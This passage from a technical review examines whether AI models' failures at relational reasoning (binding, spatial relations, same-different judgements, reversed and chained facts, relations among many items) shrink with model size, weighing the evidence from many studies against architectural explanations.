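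The relational score includes tests of binding, such as telling a brown horse and an orange cat from an orange horse and a brown cat, and tests of word order, such as preferring "a brown cat" to "cat a brown". The word-order tests hardly require the image. NegCLIP's hard negatives are captions with words swapped, much like the wrong captions in several of these tests, so part of its lead may come from practice on similar items. BLIP, a family of models that also learn to write captions and to judge whether a caption fits, beat NegCLIP on binding and on two harder tests but did worse on word order and on one test of relations.

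A more serious objection is that every model in the comparison with more than 420 million parameters learned purely by matching images to captions. Picking the right caption from a batch seldom depends on a relation, so this training does little to teach relations, even to a larger model. The study is good evidence that scaling this kind of training does not fix failures on relations, but it does not show that the design cannot represent them. NegCLIP's score suggests that different training helps even a small model.

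*UniBench* (Al-Tahan, Garrido and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to more than 50 benchmarks and again found that scale did little for relations or reasoning. The best models also struggled to recognise single handwritten digits, a task much simpler networks can do. A digit is one object, so the weakness is not confined to relations. Models may do poorly on both digits and relations because web captions rarely depend on either.

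### What captions leave out

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, tested that explanation for relations. People who write captions tend to omit what is obvious or unimportant. For a photograph of a cat to the left of a dog, most would write "a cat and a dog". Kamath and colleagues searched LAION, a public collection of about 2 billion captioned web images, for spatial phrases and checked samples by hand. They estimate that 0.1% of the captions describe a visible spatial relation, while the word "black" appears in 3.2%.

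They then tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, with different model sizes, training sets and lengths of training. The spatial test used 412 photographs, each showing two household objects, and the model had to choose among "on", "under", "left of" and "right of". Error on ImageNet fell steeply with more training compute, but spatial error did not fall. In the main comparison of five models, spatial accuracy ranged from 26.0% to 30.6%, against 25% for guessing, and one of the two smallest models did best. The standard error is about two points, so the order of the models means little.

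More data of the same kind increases the number of spatial captions but not their share. Spatial captions make up about 0.1% of LAION, which is still about 2 million captions, so their rarity may not fully explain the failures. Huang and colleagues found in their experiments that larger models did learn rare tasks. The matching objective may also matter.

Models that write answers did much better on the same photographs:

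| Model | Parameters | Spatial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7 billion | 37.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 13 billion | 61.7% |
| Molmo 7B-O | 7 billion | 75.5% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 7 billion | 87.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 7 billion | 98.3% |

LLaVA improved greatly with a larger language model. Both versions use a CLIP image encoder that their developers left unchanged, so that encoder must retain much information about position even though matching models make little use of it. But at a fixed 7 billion parameters, accuracy ranges from 37.6% to 98.3%, so training and design matter at least as much as size here. The larger LLaVA model was also no better at negation, and only slightly better at counting and at judging whether a picture shows the moment before or after an event.

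The share of spatial captions does not explain these differences well. Kamath and colleagues estimate that 4.7% of LLaVA-1.5's training texts contain a true spatial description, compared with 2.2% of Molmo's, yet Molmo scored far higher. Molmo also learned from image coordinates, which the estimate leaves out.

In a small experiment that changed the data directly, Kamath and colleagues trained the larger LLaVA model further on about 26,000 examples. Its counting accuracy was 54.4% when counting questions made up 39% of the examples and 50.7% when they made up 6.9%. The difference is about 19 of the 507 test questions, so this is weak support. The result also concerns counting, and nobody has yet run the same experiment at the scale of a full training set.

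### More images or more combinations

If captions leave relations out, collecting more of them is a poor remedy, and a more varied collection might do better. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, separated quantity from variety in a simpler problem. They tested whether a network could name two attributes of a single object when it had never seen those attributes combined.

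Suppose there are three colours and three shapes. Training might include red circles and squares, blue squares and triangles, and green triangles and circles. Each colour and shape appears in two combinations, and the test uses the remaining three: red triangles, blue circles and green squares. Networks trained this way were almost perfect on familiar combinations but much worse on new ones. With coloured handwritten digits, their accuracy at naming the digit fell by about 78%.

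Adding more images of the same combinations did not help. Uselis and colleagues increased the training set fourfold, and accuracy on new combinations stayed 60 to 80% lower than on familiar ones. But that test was nearly impossible, because each value of one attribute appeared with only one value of the other. If every red object is a circle and every circle is red, no number of images can teach a network whether "red" refers to color or shape. A fairer version, with photographs and two combinations per value, gave the same result.

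Seeing each digit in more colours did help. With ten digits, ten colours and 60,000 images in both cases, a network scored 66.0% on new digit-colour combinations after seeing each digit in four colours, and 95.1% after seeing each in eight. A Transformer showed the same pattern, with 71.0% and 94.5%.

The networks that generalized well had learned a roughly additive code, in which an object's vector is close to the sum of a vector for its colour and one for its shape. With such a code, a network can work out a new combination from familiar ones:

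blue circle = red circle + blue square − red square

Uselis and colleagues proved that if the code is exactly additive and the attribute vectors are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to identify all the others. The trained networks needed many more because they first had to learn the code. Strong additivity emerged only when training covered more than about three quarters of the combinations.

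This solution works for single objects but would not solve binding in scenes with two, as the example of the red cube and blue sphere showed. The experiments therefore support the view that variety matters more than quantity for recombining attributes, but they do not test relations. The trained networks were also all roughly the same size, so the experiments do not show whether a larger network could learn the same code from fewer combinations.

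### A preference for relations that grew with size

Minegishi and colleagues report the clearest failure that shrank. They asked models to match a new scene to two samples, either by pattern or by objects. In their main test, each sample had three objects of one shape, with a pattern in their colours and another in their sizes. The relational match repeated both patterns in a shape that neither sample used. The object match broke the pattern and mixed objects copied from the samples, so it had more than one shape.

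There were 729 such problems. The researchers gave each problem twice, with the two candidates in opposite order, so a model that always chose the first image would score exactly 50%. These are the percentages of relational choices when the models answered without reasoning first:

| Family | Relational choices, from the smallest model to the largest |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 2B: 26.3; 4B: 74.3; 26B: 99.7; 31B: 100 |
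| Qwen3.5 | 0.8B: 50.0; 2B: 47.4; 4B: 77.3; 9B: 89.3; 27B: 85.9 |
| InternVL3 | 1B: 50.1; 2B: 49.5; 8B: 28.9; 14B: 54.1; 38B: 100 |

InternVL3 seems to get worse between 2 billion and 8 billion parameters before it improves. Minegishi and colleagues explain that the two smallest models had no consistent preference, whereas the 8-billion-parameter model had learned to match objects. If so, the dip reflects some progress, because the model had started to compare the scenes, though by the wrong feature. A test of only the three smallest models would have shown a clear case of inverse scaling.

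The models within these families differ in more than size. Gemma's 26-billion-parameter model uses only about 4 billion parameters at a time, roughly as many as the smaller model that scored 74.3%. InternVL3's largest model has an image encoder of about 6 billion parameters, while the smaller ones share an encoder of about 300 million, so the jump from 54.1% to 100% could come from better vision. Given the trend in three families, size probably helps, but none of them isolates the effect of the language model's size.

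The researchers also built 64 problems in which the samples shared only the number of objects, to check that the result was not limited to colour and size patterns. For example, if the samples showed three red squares and three blue triangles, three green circles would be the relational match and five red squares the object match. The share of relational choices rose from 47.7% in Qwen3.5's 2-billion-parameter model to 93.8% in its 9-billion-parameter model, and from 25.8% in InternVL3's 8-billion-parameter model to 98.4% in its 38-billion-parameter model.

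Gemma's 26-billion-parameter model was almost perfect on patterns but scored only 57.0% on number, up from 26.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model. Among frontier models, GPT-5.4 scored 100% on patterns and 82.5% on number, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% and 93.0%. So a model family can appear to have solved relations on one test and still have room to improve on another.

A model can score low here even if it can detect the relation. The smallest Gemma model chose the relational match 26.3% of the time when it answered directly and 83.6% when told to think step by step. It could evidently detect the relation but did not use it by default. The same instruction made almost no difference to the smallest Qwen3.5 and InternVL3 models, which stayed near 50%.

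Minegishi and colleagues' internal analysis suggests why. They measured how similar the model's activations were for the four images at each layer. In Qwen3.5's 4-billion- and 9-billion-parameter models, activations for the object match were more similar to those for the samples in early layers, and activations for the relational match were more similar in later layers. The switch came about 45% of the way through the 4-billion-parameter model and 30% of the way through the 9-billion-parameter model. It never came in the 0.8-billion-parameter model. The larger models therefore still compare objects, but a later comparison of patterns overrides the result.

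Similar activations do not prove that a model uses them, so the researchers also intervened on attention heads and found that a few accounted for most of the effect on the model's choice. Switching off the three most important relational heads in Gemma's 26-billion-parameter model reduced its relational choices from 100% to 50% on 60 judgements. When the model reasoned step by step with those heads still off, it returned to 100%, so written reasoning must provide another way to reach the answer. This test did not compare the result with switching off three random heads. The researchers did make that comparison on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles about coloured grids, where removing the relational heads hurt performance more than removing random ones.

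At least for the Qwen3.5 family, this fits the view that the failure shrinks with scale, because larger models develop a comparison that the smallest one lacks. It is less clear whether parameter count, training data or the image encoder made that possible, and the test covers simple drawings, not spatial relations in photographs.

### Same or different: a verdict that changed

Researchers have revised their conclusions about sameness several times. Ricci and colleagues trained convolutional networks to judge whether two patterns in an image were identical. The networks often failed to learn the task, and larger ones were no more reliable. This looked like a limit of convolutional networks in general.

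Later networks learned the task, but only for images like those in their training set. *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory* (Puebla and Bowers, 2023) summarizes the pair's 2022 study of convolutional networks trained to compare irregular outlines. The networks did well on new outlines and on similar shapes such as polygons, but often failed on arrows or figures made of lines. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* reports that more depth was not enough to fix this, since ResNet-50 and the much deeper ResNet-152 both stayed at chance on the line figures, even after pretraining on more than a million photographs.

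Puebla and Bowers then compared ResNet-50 with five architectures that add components intended for relations, such as an external memory or a mechanism for separating objects. They trained every model on 28,000 images of outlines and tested it on 14 sets of images, most of which contained unfamiliar kinds of shape. Some of the five did better than ResNet-50 on the sets where it was weakest, but none did well on every set. One with an external memory stayed at chance even on the familiar outlines, and could learn sameness only if each object appeared alone in the centre of a separate image.

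Pretraining changed the results. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) compared a convolutional network, ResNet-50, with a vision Transformer. They started each network with random weights, weights pretrained on ImageNet, or weights from CLIP, then trained it on 6,400 images of paired objects. The objects were outlines, handwritten characters, coloured shapes or photographs.

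The Transformer and the convolutional network both stayed near chance on new outlines when they started from random weights, but came close to 100% when they started from CLIP's weights. After training only on outlines, the CLIP Transformer scored 97.7% on characters, 99.1% on coloured shapes and 96.7% on photographs, while the CLIP convolutional network scored between 82.0% and 86.9%. The CLIP Transformer also scored 80 to 90% on realistic three-dimensional scenes, where two copies of an object could differ in rotation and lighting, so it was not just comparing pixels.

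For a given network, only pretraining changed between failure and success, so size cannot explain the improvement. Size could still explain the Transformer's lead over ResNet-50, since the Transformer has 86 million parameters and ResNet-50 has 23 million. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore tested a convolutional network with 89 million parameters. With ImageNet pretraining, it trailed the Transformer by about as much as ResNet-50 did, which suggests that the lead comes from architecture rather than size.

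It is harder to tell what about CLIP's pretraining helped, because the quantity of data, its variety and the use of language all changed together. CLIP had learned from 400 million images, many more than the ImageNet models, and from captions that sometimes contain words like "same" or "two of".

The final training images also mattered. A CLIP Transformer whose final training used photographs scored 100% on new photographs but 50.0%, which is chance, on outlines. It could compare photographs by colour and texture, which the outlines lacked. Training on outlines forced the network to compare shapes, which also worked on all the other kinds of image. But one of the five training runs on outlines generalized much worse than the others, so a researcher who trained only one network might have reached the wrong conclusion.

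CLIP's image encoder supports almost perfect judgements of sameness after a little further training. Even with the encoder unchanged, simple probes scored 80 to 100% on new objects of the kinds they had trained on. But CLIP did poorly on relations when Al-Tahan and colleagues used it in the ordinary way, by comparing an image with two captions. Although they tested different relations, the results suggest that a model can score poorly on matching even when its image encoder contains useful relational information.

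The most recent step removed the need for pretraining. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* went back to the small convolutional networks of the earliest studies and trained them on ten kinds of shape. With ordinary training, networks with two, four and six convolutional layers averaged about 50% accuracy, apart from a few successes on particular shapes.

Meta-learning used the same images but divided them into small episodes. In each episode, a copy of the network was trained on four to ten labelled examples of one kind of shape and then tested with three new questions about it. Meta-learning adjusted the network's starting parameters so that this brief training would improve performance on the new questions. A general way of comparing objects helps with this much more than memorizing particular shapes.

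The six-layer network became almost perfect on all ten kinds of shape. When the researchers left each kind out of training in turn, the network still scored about 95% or more on the omitted kind in seven of the ten cases. It did worse on arrows, lines and scrambled figures but remained above chance. This test differs slightly from the one Puebla and Bowers used, because meta-learning normally lets the network practise on a few labelled examples of the new shape before it answers.

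Making the network deeper helped with meta-learning but achieved almost nothing with ordinary training. The two-layer network stayed at chance on most shapes even with meta-learning, so depth was necessary. A scaling study that used only ordinary training would have found almost no improvement and might have led researchers to blame the architecture, even though the architecture could do the task when trained with meta-learning.

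### Drawing a relation

Image generators have the reverse task of producing a picture in which the relation holds. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), by Jiahui Yu and colleagues at Google, introduced Parti, which converts a text prompt into a sequence of image tokens, much as a language model generates words. Parti is a rare case of one design trained at several sizes, with versions of 350 million, 750 million, 3 billion and 20 billion parameters.

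People comparing images from the two largest versions judged that the 20-billion-parameter model matched the prompt better 75.9% of the time. They were judging the whole prompt, including objects, colours, style and written words, so the result does not show how much relations improved. Yu and colleagues still found misplaced objects and wrong counts among the largest model's errors.

Colin Conwell and Tomer Ullman tested relations separately in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation* (2022). They gave OpenAI's DALL-E 2 prompts for 15 basic relations, such as one thing being under another or one person helping another, and asked 169 people which pictures matched the prompts. The participants judged that only about 22% of the pictures did. The result shows a weakness but not its cause, because the study tested a single model.

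One possible cause is DALL-E 2's design, which generates each image from a CLIP vector that may not preserve which property belongs to which object. Its developers reported that it confused these pairings more often than GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI generator that did not depend on a CLIP vector. This result concerns binding rather than relations, but it suggests that the problem lies in how the model represents the prompt.

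Training captions can also make a difference. In 2023, OpenAI's developers attributed much of DALL-E 3's greater accuracy in following prompts to training on longer, more detailed captions written by another model. This fits Kamath and colleagues' argument that ordinary captions omit relations. But generators have changed in design, captions and size together, so a newer model that draws relations correctly is not evidence that size alone would have been enough.

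## Evidence from language: reversed facts, chained facts and relations among many items

Most of the image studies compared models that differed in more than size. Text makes it easier to separate the causes, because researchers can invent people and facts that no model has seen and control how the training text presents them.

### Facts that models learn in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned language models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". When given the name, the models could complete the sentence. When asked who composed Abyssal Melodies, they gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. This failure occurred in GPT-3 models across a 500-fold range of sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

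The team also tested GPT-4 on real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Zhang (2025), who considers the failure architectural, cites these results in *Comprehension Without Competence*. This comparison is less clean, because much more is written about a celebrity such as Tom Cruise than about his mother.

These models may fail because training never rewarded the reverse direction, rather than because they cannot represent the relation. They learn to predict each word from the words before it, so a sentence that names the composer before the work trains them to predict the work from the composer, but not the reverse.

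Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, trained GPT-2-style models from scratch to find out why models fail to reverse facts. A model might not have learned that "father" and "son" are inverses, or it might have learned this but be unable to recall a fact in the opposite order.

Their text described small groups of invented people. For the training groups it gave each relation both ways, as in "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A". For a separate set of test groups it gave only one of the two. The researchers varied the number of training groups, the number of differently worded paragraphs per group, the number of passes through the text and the number of layers. They then tested inversion (father and son) and symmetry (friend and friend) in two ways:

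- *From memory.* The text said only that A is the father of B, and the model had to answer "Who is the son of A?"
- *From the prompt.* The model read "A is the father of B. B is the son of" and had to finish the sentence, with names it had never seen.

With 2,000 training groups, 12-layer models scored above 95% from memory but near zero from the prompt. Beyond 2,000 groups, accuracy from the prompt rose abruptly, eventually passing 95%. When the prompt ended in a question instead of an unfinished sentence, this rise came after about 20,000 groups. Accuracy from memory fell below 5% at 200,000 groups. Adding layers improved it substantially, so the names were probably competing for limited capacity in the model.

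In this experiment, learning the rule depended mostly on the amount of relational text, while storing the facts depended on model size. Learning the rule still required some depth. Two-layer models reached about 85% from the prompt once they had more than 10,000 groups, but one-layer models stayed low regardless of the amount of text.

The threshold depends on the model and the relation. When Zhu and colleagues continued training an existing GPT-2 model on their text, its inversion accuracy was 38% after 30,000 groups and 99% after 50,000. Its accuracy on a rule that links three people (the father of one's father is one's grandfather) was still near 0% at 50,000 groups and reached 47.6% at 100,000. Wording mattered too. With 10,000 groups, inversion accuracy was 13.5% with one paragraph per group and 95% with ten differently worded ones, though ten paragraphs also contain ten times as much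 text.

A model could pass the prompt test without understanding "son", because the right answer in the example above is the only other person in the prompt and the model could just copy the name. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that such shortcuts are possible. The threshold may therefore partly mark the point at which models learn to copy unfamiliar names. Most of the results also come from a single training run.

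Their evidence about word order is stronger. If the stored sentence is "A is the father of B", a model can answer "Who is the son of A?" by recalling forwards, because B follows A. "Who is the father of B?" requires backward recall, and accuracy on it was far lower, although the text had stated the answer outright. The gap was about as large for "friend", where both directions use the same word, so confusion between "father" and "son" cannot explain it.

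The gap almost disappeared for people's jobs, which the training text gave in both orders. It was also absent in a diffusion language model, which does not generate text from left to right. The same architecture at the same size can therefore store a fact so that it can be recalled in both directions. This suggests that models fail at reversal because training does not reward it, rather than because of a representational limit. Zhu and colleagues did not test backward recall in the existing GPT-2 model, so their evidence for two-way text as a remedy comes only from models trained on artificial text.

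### Chaining two stored facts

To say when Ann's closest friend was born, a model must recall who the friend is and then that person's date of birth. This is much easier if the model writes down the friend's name first. The failure appears when the model has to answer immediately.

Sohee Yang and colleagues (2024) looked for each step of recalling a chained fact inside Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. For a prompt about the mother of the singer of "Superstition", they first checked whether the description of the singer strengthened the signal for Stevie Wonder in the model's activations. They then checked whether strengthening that signal brought the answer closer to the one the model gives when the prompt names Stevie Wonder. Evidence for the first step grew clearly with model size, but evidence for the second did not.

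Later work is consistent with this. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), several analyses found that even when a model retrieves the linking person, its later layers often don't use this information. One proposed reason is that the model identifies the person too late, after the layers that could have supplied the second fact.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, tested whether model size or training text was responsible. They invented 100,000 people, each with six attributes, a friend and an enemy. The training text contained single facts about everyone, and for some people it also contained two-step statements, such as when someone's friend was born.

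For people described only by single facts, models with 124, 354 and 774 million parameters recalled 93 to 94% of those facts but answered only 1% of two-step questions. Training on two-step questions about other people did not help. For people who had appeared in two-step statements, accuracy rose to as much as 76%. These statements helped when they left out the linking person's name, as the questions do, but had almost no effect by themselves when they included the name.

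Karmim and colleagues attribute the failure to training rather than limited capacity, but their results only partly support this. Their models were all small and varied only sixfold in size, so the results cannot show what a much larger model would do with the same text. The 76% also doesn't show that the models learned to chain facts. The training text seems to have stated many of the combined facts directly, so the models may have recalled them in one step. Even the best models scored 1% on three-step questions, and the researchers conclude that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable rule.

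*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that larger models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, could not combine two invented facts they had learned in further training, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they already knew from ordinary text. The models therefore had some way of chaining facts, but it did not work on every fact they could recall.

By January 2026, frontier models could chain facts they already knew moderately well without writing out the steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* uses questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Answering immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions right, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4. If each link after the first succeeded 60% of the time, three-step accuracy would be 36%, close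 to Gemini's score. The failure seems to have shifted to longer chains, much as it shifted to longer lists in Laber and colleagues' experiments.

These results show that current designs can do two-step recall, but not that size explains the improvement. The developers do not publish the models' sizes, and training changed as well. Claude Opus 4 also did better than its successor, Opus 4.5.

### Chaining facts in the prompt

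When the facts are in the prompt, the model doesn't need to have stored them. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens of web text. In one test, the prompt included the birth years of three people, followed by three statements that each matched a new person to one of the first three born in the same year. The model had to give the birth year of someone in the second group without writing anything first.

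Guessing among the three years gives 33%. Only the 8-billion-parameter Transformers did noticeably better, at about 50%, or 25% after correcting for guessing. Most of that gain disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. All the models trained on one trillion tokens scored at least 99% when they only had to repeat a year that the prompt stated directly, so the weakness was selective. It may be starting to shrink at 8 billion parameters, but one modest gain does not establish a trend. Allen-Zhu expects larger models to learn the skill and suggests adding reasoning examples early in training.

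The same study found a clear difference between designs on an easier task. Each model read five people's birth years, mixed with unrelated text, and had to recall one of them. With 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, the 8-billion-parameter Transformers scored above 97%. "Linear" models, which compress their input into a fixed-size memory, scored at most 68.2%, although they matched or beat the Transformers on standard benchmarks.

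Allen-Zhu thinks this is probably not a structural limit, though it looks like one. The memory in each layer of the largest linear models holds about a million numbers, far more than five names and years need. One linear design also improved steadily with size, from 47.9% at 1.3 billion parameters to 68.2% at 8 billion. The more likely explanation is that a linear model has to learn what to keep before it sees the question, while a Transformer can look back at every earlier token. So a design can make a skill much slower to learn without making it impossible.

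### Relations among many items

Fesser, Ektefaie and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL*, built a benchmark around what they call relational complexity, the smallest number of independent items that a solver must hold in mind together to apply a relation. In principle, this is the same as arity. They distinguish it from the difficulty of working out what each item is. For example, finding the largest structure that two molecules share is harder than comparing their chemical formulas, but both tasks relate two molecules.

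In the mathematical tasks, the model sees a grid or three-dimensional block of numbers with one missing and chooses among eight answers, so guessing scores 12.5%. For some rules, relational complexity stays the same however large the grid becomes. For others it grows with the number of columns, n. The benchmark's project page, *Exploring relational reasoning capabilities in LLMs with REL*, gives these accuracies, in per cent:

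| Rule | Relational complexity | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All entries are equal | 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Each entry changes by a fixed amount along the row | 2 | 96.6 | 96.8 | 98.6 |
| Every row has the same n values in a different order | n | 79.8 | 58.8 | 54.2 |
| The last entry adds or subtracts the others in its row | n | 28.0 | 23.6 | 16.8 |
| Each entry combines four earlier ones | 4 | 79.2 | 71.6 | 74.2 |
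| Each entry combines five earlier ones | 5 | 59.4 | 50.8 | 54.2 |
| Each entry is the sum of its neighbours, modulo 7 | 6 | 10.6 | 12.2 | 10.8 |

The number of entries alone does not determine difficulty. On the two simplest rules, all three models scored at least 91% even with 900 entries. On the rules that combine four or five entries, the models did better with larger inputs, which contain more examples of the rule.

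It is less clear that relational complexity is responsible. In the add-or-subtract task, the model has to work out from the other rows which columns to add and which to subtract. A grid with nine columns allows 256 combinations, and one with thirty allows more than 500 million. Once the model has the signs, it can process the numbers one at a time, keeping a running total. Fesser and colleagues use the same reasoning to give a chemistry task with 50 molecules a complexity of two. For the neighbour task, the paper counts six neighbours, but the procedure in its appendix adds up only four. If the procedure is right, this task has the same complexity as one on which the models averaged about 75%, and something else must explain why they scored no better than guessing.

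In the main biology task, the model receives DNA sequences and a family tree, and must find the species that share a stretch of DNA but are not closely related. The number of such species is the relational complexity, which can vary while the number of species in the tree stays fixed. Accuracy averaged 35% with four such species and about 1% with 25. In regressions that included sequence length, prompt length and other factors, relational complexity explained the largest share of the variation for each model.

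But the scoring counts an answer as correct only if it names exactly the right set of species. Suppose a model has the same independent chance of getting each one right. To score 35% with four species, that chance must be about 77%. The table compares the scores this would produce with the average of the three models' actual scores:

| Species to find | Actual accuracy | Expected from exact match alone |
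|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35% | 35% |
| 5 | 34% | 27% |
| 10 | 13% | 7% |
| 15 | 6% | 2% |
| 20 | 3% | 0.5% |
| 25 | 0.9% | 0.1% |

Exact-match scoring alone would produce an even steeper fall, so the decline does not show that each species becomes harder to find as their number grows. Accuracy was lower with two species (15%) than with four, although the paper describes a steady decline. The two-species problems include versions with very short stretches of DNA or very large trees, which may explain the low score.

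Guessing distorts the chemistry results. The average score falls from 65.7% on the easiest of three tasks to 38.1% and 26.0% on the others. But the easiest task is a yes-or-no question, so correcting for guessing lowers its score to 31% and removes most of the apparent decline.

Raising the limit on written reasoning from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens helped little. It improved accuracy by 2 to 3% on two of the mathematical tasks and changed the chemistry scores by 0.4% on average. A worked example raised the chemistry scores by 3 to 7 points on problems with fewer than 20 molecules, but did not change the order of the tasks. Fesser and colleagues infer that arity limited performance, not too few reasoning steps. They may be right, but 16,384 tokens could still be too few for problems that require a long search.

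REL cannot show the effect of scale because it compares only one model from each of three developers. In June 2026 its project page still listed only those three models, all from late 2025, so its scores are weak evidence about the stronger models released since. The three models failed on some problems with many interdependent items, but the benchmark has not yet shown that arity caused the failures.

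### Composition and analogy in small Transformers

The effect of size is much easier to isolate in very small models. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a separate study from the one on coloured scenes, compared two relational skills in models trained from scratch. It usually used 20 invented items in two groups of ten. Every ordered pair within a group had a labelled relation, and the pattern of labels was the same in both groups.

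In the composition test, the model had to follow two relations in a row, in a combination that was not in its training data. In the analogy test, it had to identify which item in the second group corresponds to a given item in the first. The training data included most of these matches, and the model had to infer the rest from the shared pattern of relations.

Composition improved consistently as the models grew, but analogy did not. Models with a width of 64 (the length of the vector that represents each item) almost never learned analogy. Models with widths of 128 and 256 learned it more often, but a width of 512 made it harder again. Deeper models could also do worse than shallow ones. From these curves alone, one might conclude that analogy needs a different architecture.

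However, every model in the comparison used the same learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. A rate that suits a small network can be too high or too low for a larger one. When Minegishi and colleagues tried several rates for the deeper models, those models reached high accuracy on analogies. The researchers caution that the deeper models' poor results can come from the training settings rather than the architecture. They do not report the same check for width, so it is still possible that making a model very wide lowers its accuracy on analogies.

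Other training choices also affected analogy more than composition. A moderate penalty on large parameters made models learn analogies sooner, while a strong penalty prevented them from learning analogies but left composition intact. Analogy failed when there were too few kinds of relation to tell the items apart. Because analogy is so sensitive to training choices, a fair comparison of model sizes requires tuning each size separately, as Allen-Zhu did by training each configuration at its two or three best learning rates.

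Larger models are not always better at composition either. In *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2022) tested models on translating sentences with unfamiliar combinations of parts into formal expressions. When they trained all of a model's parameters on the task, larger models generally did no better or did worse. When they only gave examples in the prompt, larger models did better, up to 540 billion parameters, but much smaller models trained on the task usually still beat them.

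### Consistent mistakes that a larger model avoids

A model can repeat a mistake without having a structural fault, although people sometimes take repeated mistakes as a sign of one because they expect a lack of ability to produce more scattered errors. Lin and Huang (2026) give counterexamples in *Where Larger Models Excel*. They compared Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion, on problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and programming. The larger models scored about 6 and 7 points higher on average.

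Lin and Huang ran each model ten times on every question and kept the questions on which the larger model was right at least six more times than the smaller one. This left 115 questions for Qwen3 and 106 for GPT-OSS. On these, the smaller models tended to go wrong at the same stage in every run, usually when expressing the problem mathematically or carrying out the solution. The larger models more often identified the conditions an answer must satisfy and used them to rule out possibilities. This is partly a relational skill, because several conditions have to hold at once.

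So a small model can repeatedly make the same kind of mistake on a problem that a larger model in its family usually solves. The study cannot show how common this is, because it kept only questions on which the larger model had a clear advantage. Its explanation of why the larger models did better is also one-sided. Lin and Huang had another language model compare the written reasoning, but they told it which answer was correct and asked it to explain why the model that gave that answer succeeded.

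### Is the architecture to blame?

Zhang makes the strongest case for an architectural explanation. Language models can often explain a procedure perfectly and then fail to carry it out, such as describing how to compare decimals and then judging 9.11 to be larger than 9.9. Zhang attributes this to three features of Transformers trained to predict the next word:

- The vector for a word or number blends all its uses, so "9.11" carries associations with a date as well as a quantity.
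- The parts of the network that must produce new results cannot calculate exactly, and store familiar patterns instead.
- Training treats explanations and worked calculations as separate text to predict, so learning one does not guide the other.

Zhang extends this to relations, using the reversal failure and a puzzle about how many sisters Alice's brother has, given that Alice has four sisters and one brother. The answer is five, including Alice, but GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus often got it wrong. Zhang says that scale, data and prompting are not the cause, and predicts that the problem will persist across model sizes unless the architecture changes. The claim applies to models working without external tools or written reasoning steps.

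The reversal experiments count against this explanation, because Zhu and colleagues largely removed the gap by giving facts in both orders, without changing the architecture. The analogy experiments are also hard to reconcile with it, since changing the learning rate was enough to make the failing deeper models succeed. The evidence from two-step recall is mixed. Small models failed at every size that Karmim and colleagues tried, as Zhang would predict, but Gemini 3 Pro answered most two-step questions without writing any steps.

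The theoretical argument also has gaps. A network can choose the right word without calculating exactly, as long as its approximation still gives that word the highest score. A network whose attention layers cannot produce the answer themselves does not necessarily have to memorize every case, since later layers could learn a general rule. Multiplication is also in TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, but Zhang says it lies outside that class and uses this as evidence that Transformers cannot multiply in a single pass.

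Most of the direct evidence comes from one model, LLaMA2-7B-chat. Zhang found that the model's vectors for explanations of arithmetic lie far from its vectors for worked calculations. The two kinds of text differ so much in wording that their vectors would probably lie far apart in any model, and distance alone does not prevent a later layer from using both.

A narrower version of the architectural view is better supported. Zhang cites a 2024 proof by Binghui Peng and colleagues that a single Transformer layer cannot chain two functions, such as "parent of" applied twice, when the number of possible people is large enough. The one-layer models of Minegishi and colleagues could chain relations among 20 items, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns large sets. Like the bound of Sanford and colleagues on matching triples, the theorem applies only to single layers.

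## Tests that need no larger model

Comparing model sizes can show that a failure persists, but not why. The model may never receive the information it needs, or it may receive it and not use it. Researchers can often find out with one or more of six tests on a model of fixed size. This table gives what each hypothesis predicts:

| Test | If the failure would shrink with scale | If a representational limit causes it |
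|---|---|---|
| Train a probe on the activations | The probe may or may not find the relation, since a small model can drop it or fail to use it | No probe finds it after the stage that loses it |
| Fine-tune on the relation | Accuracy rises, perhaps at some cost to other skills | Accuracy stays low, even on the training examples |
| Present the same input in another form | Accuracy rises if the new form takes less work | Accuracy rises only if the new form avoids the step that the design cannot do |
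| Let the model write out steps | Accuracy often rises, because each step is easier | Accuracy rises only if the limit is on what one pass through the network can compute |
| Swap in a pairwise module at equal parameter count | Accuracy changes little | The new module succeeds and the old one keeps failing |
| Shrink the task | The model fits the training data and handles new cases | The model cannot fit even the training data |

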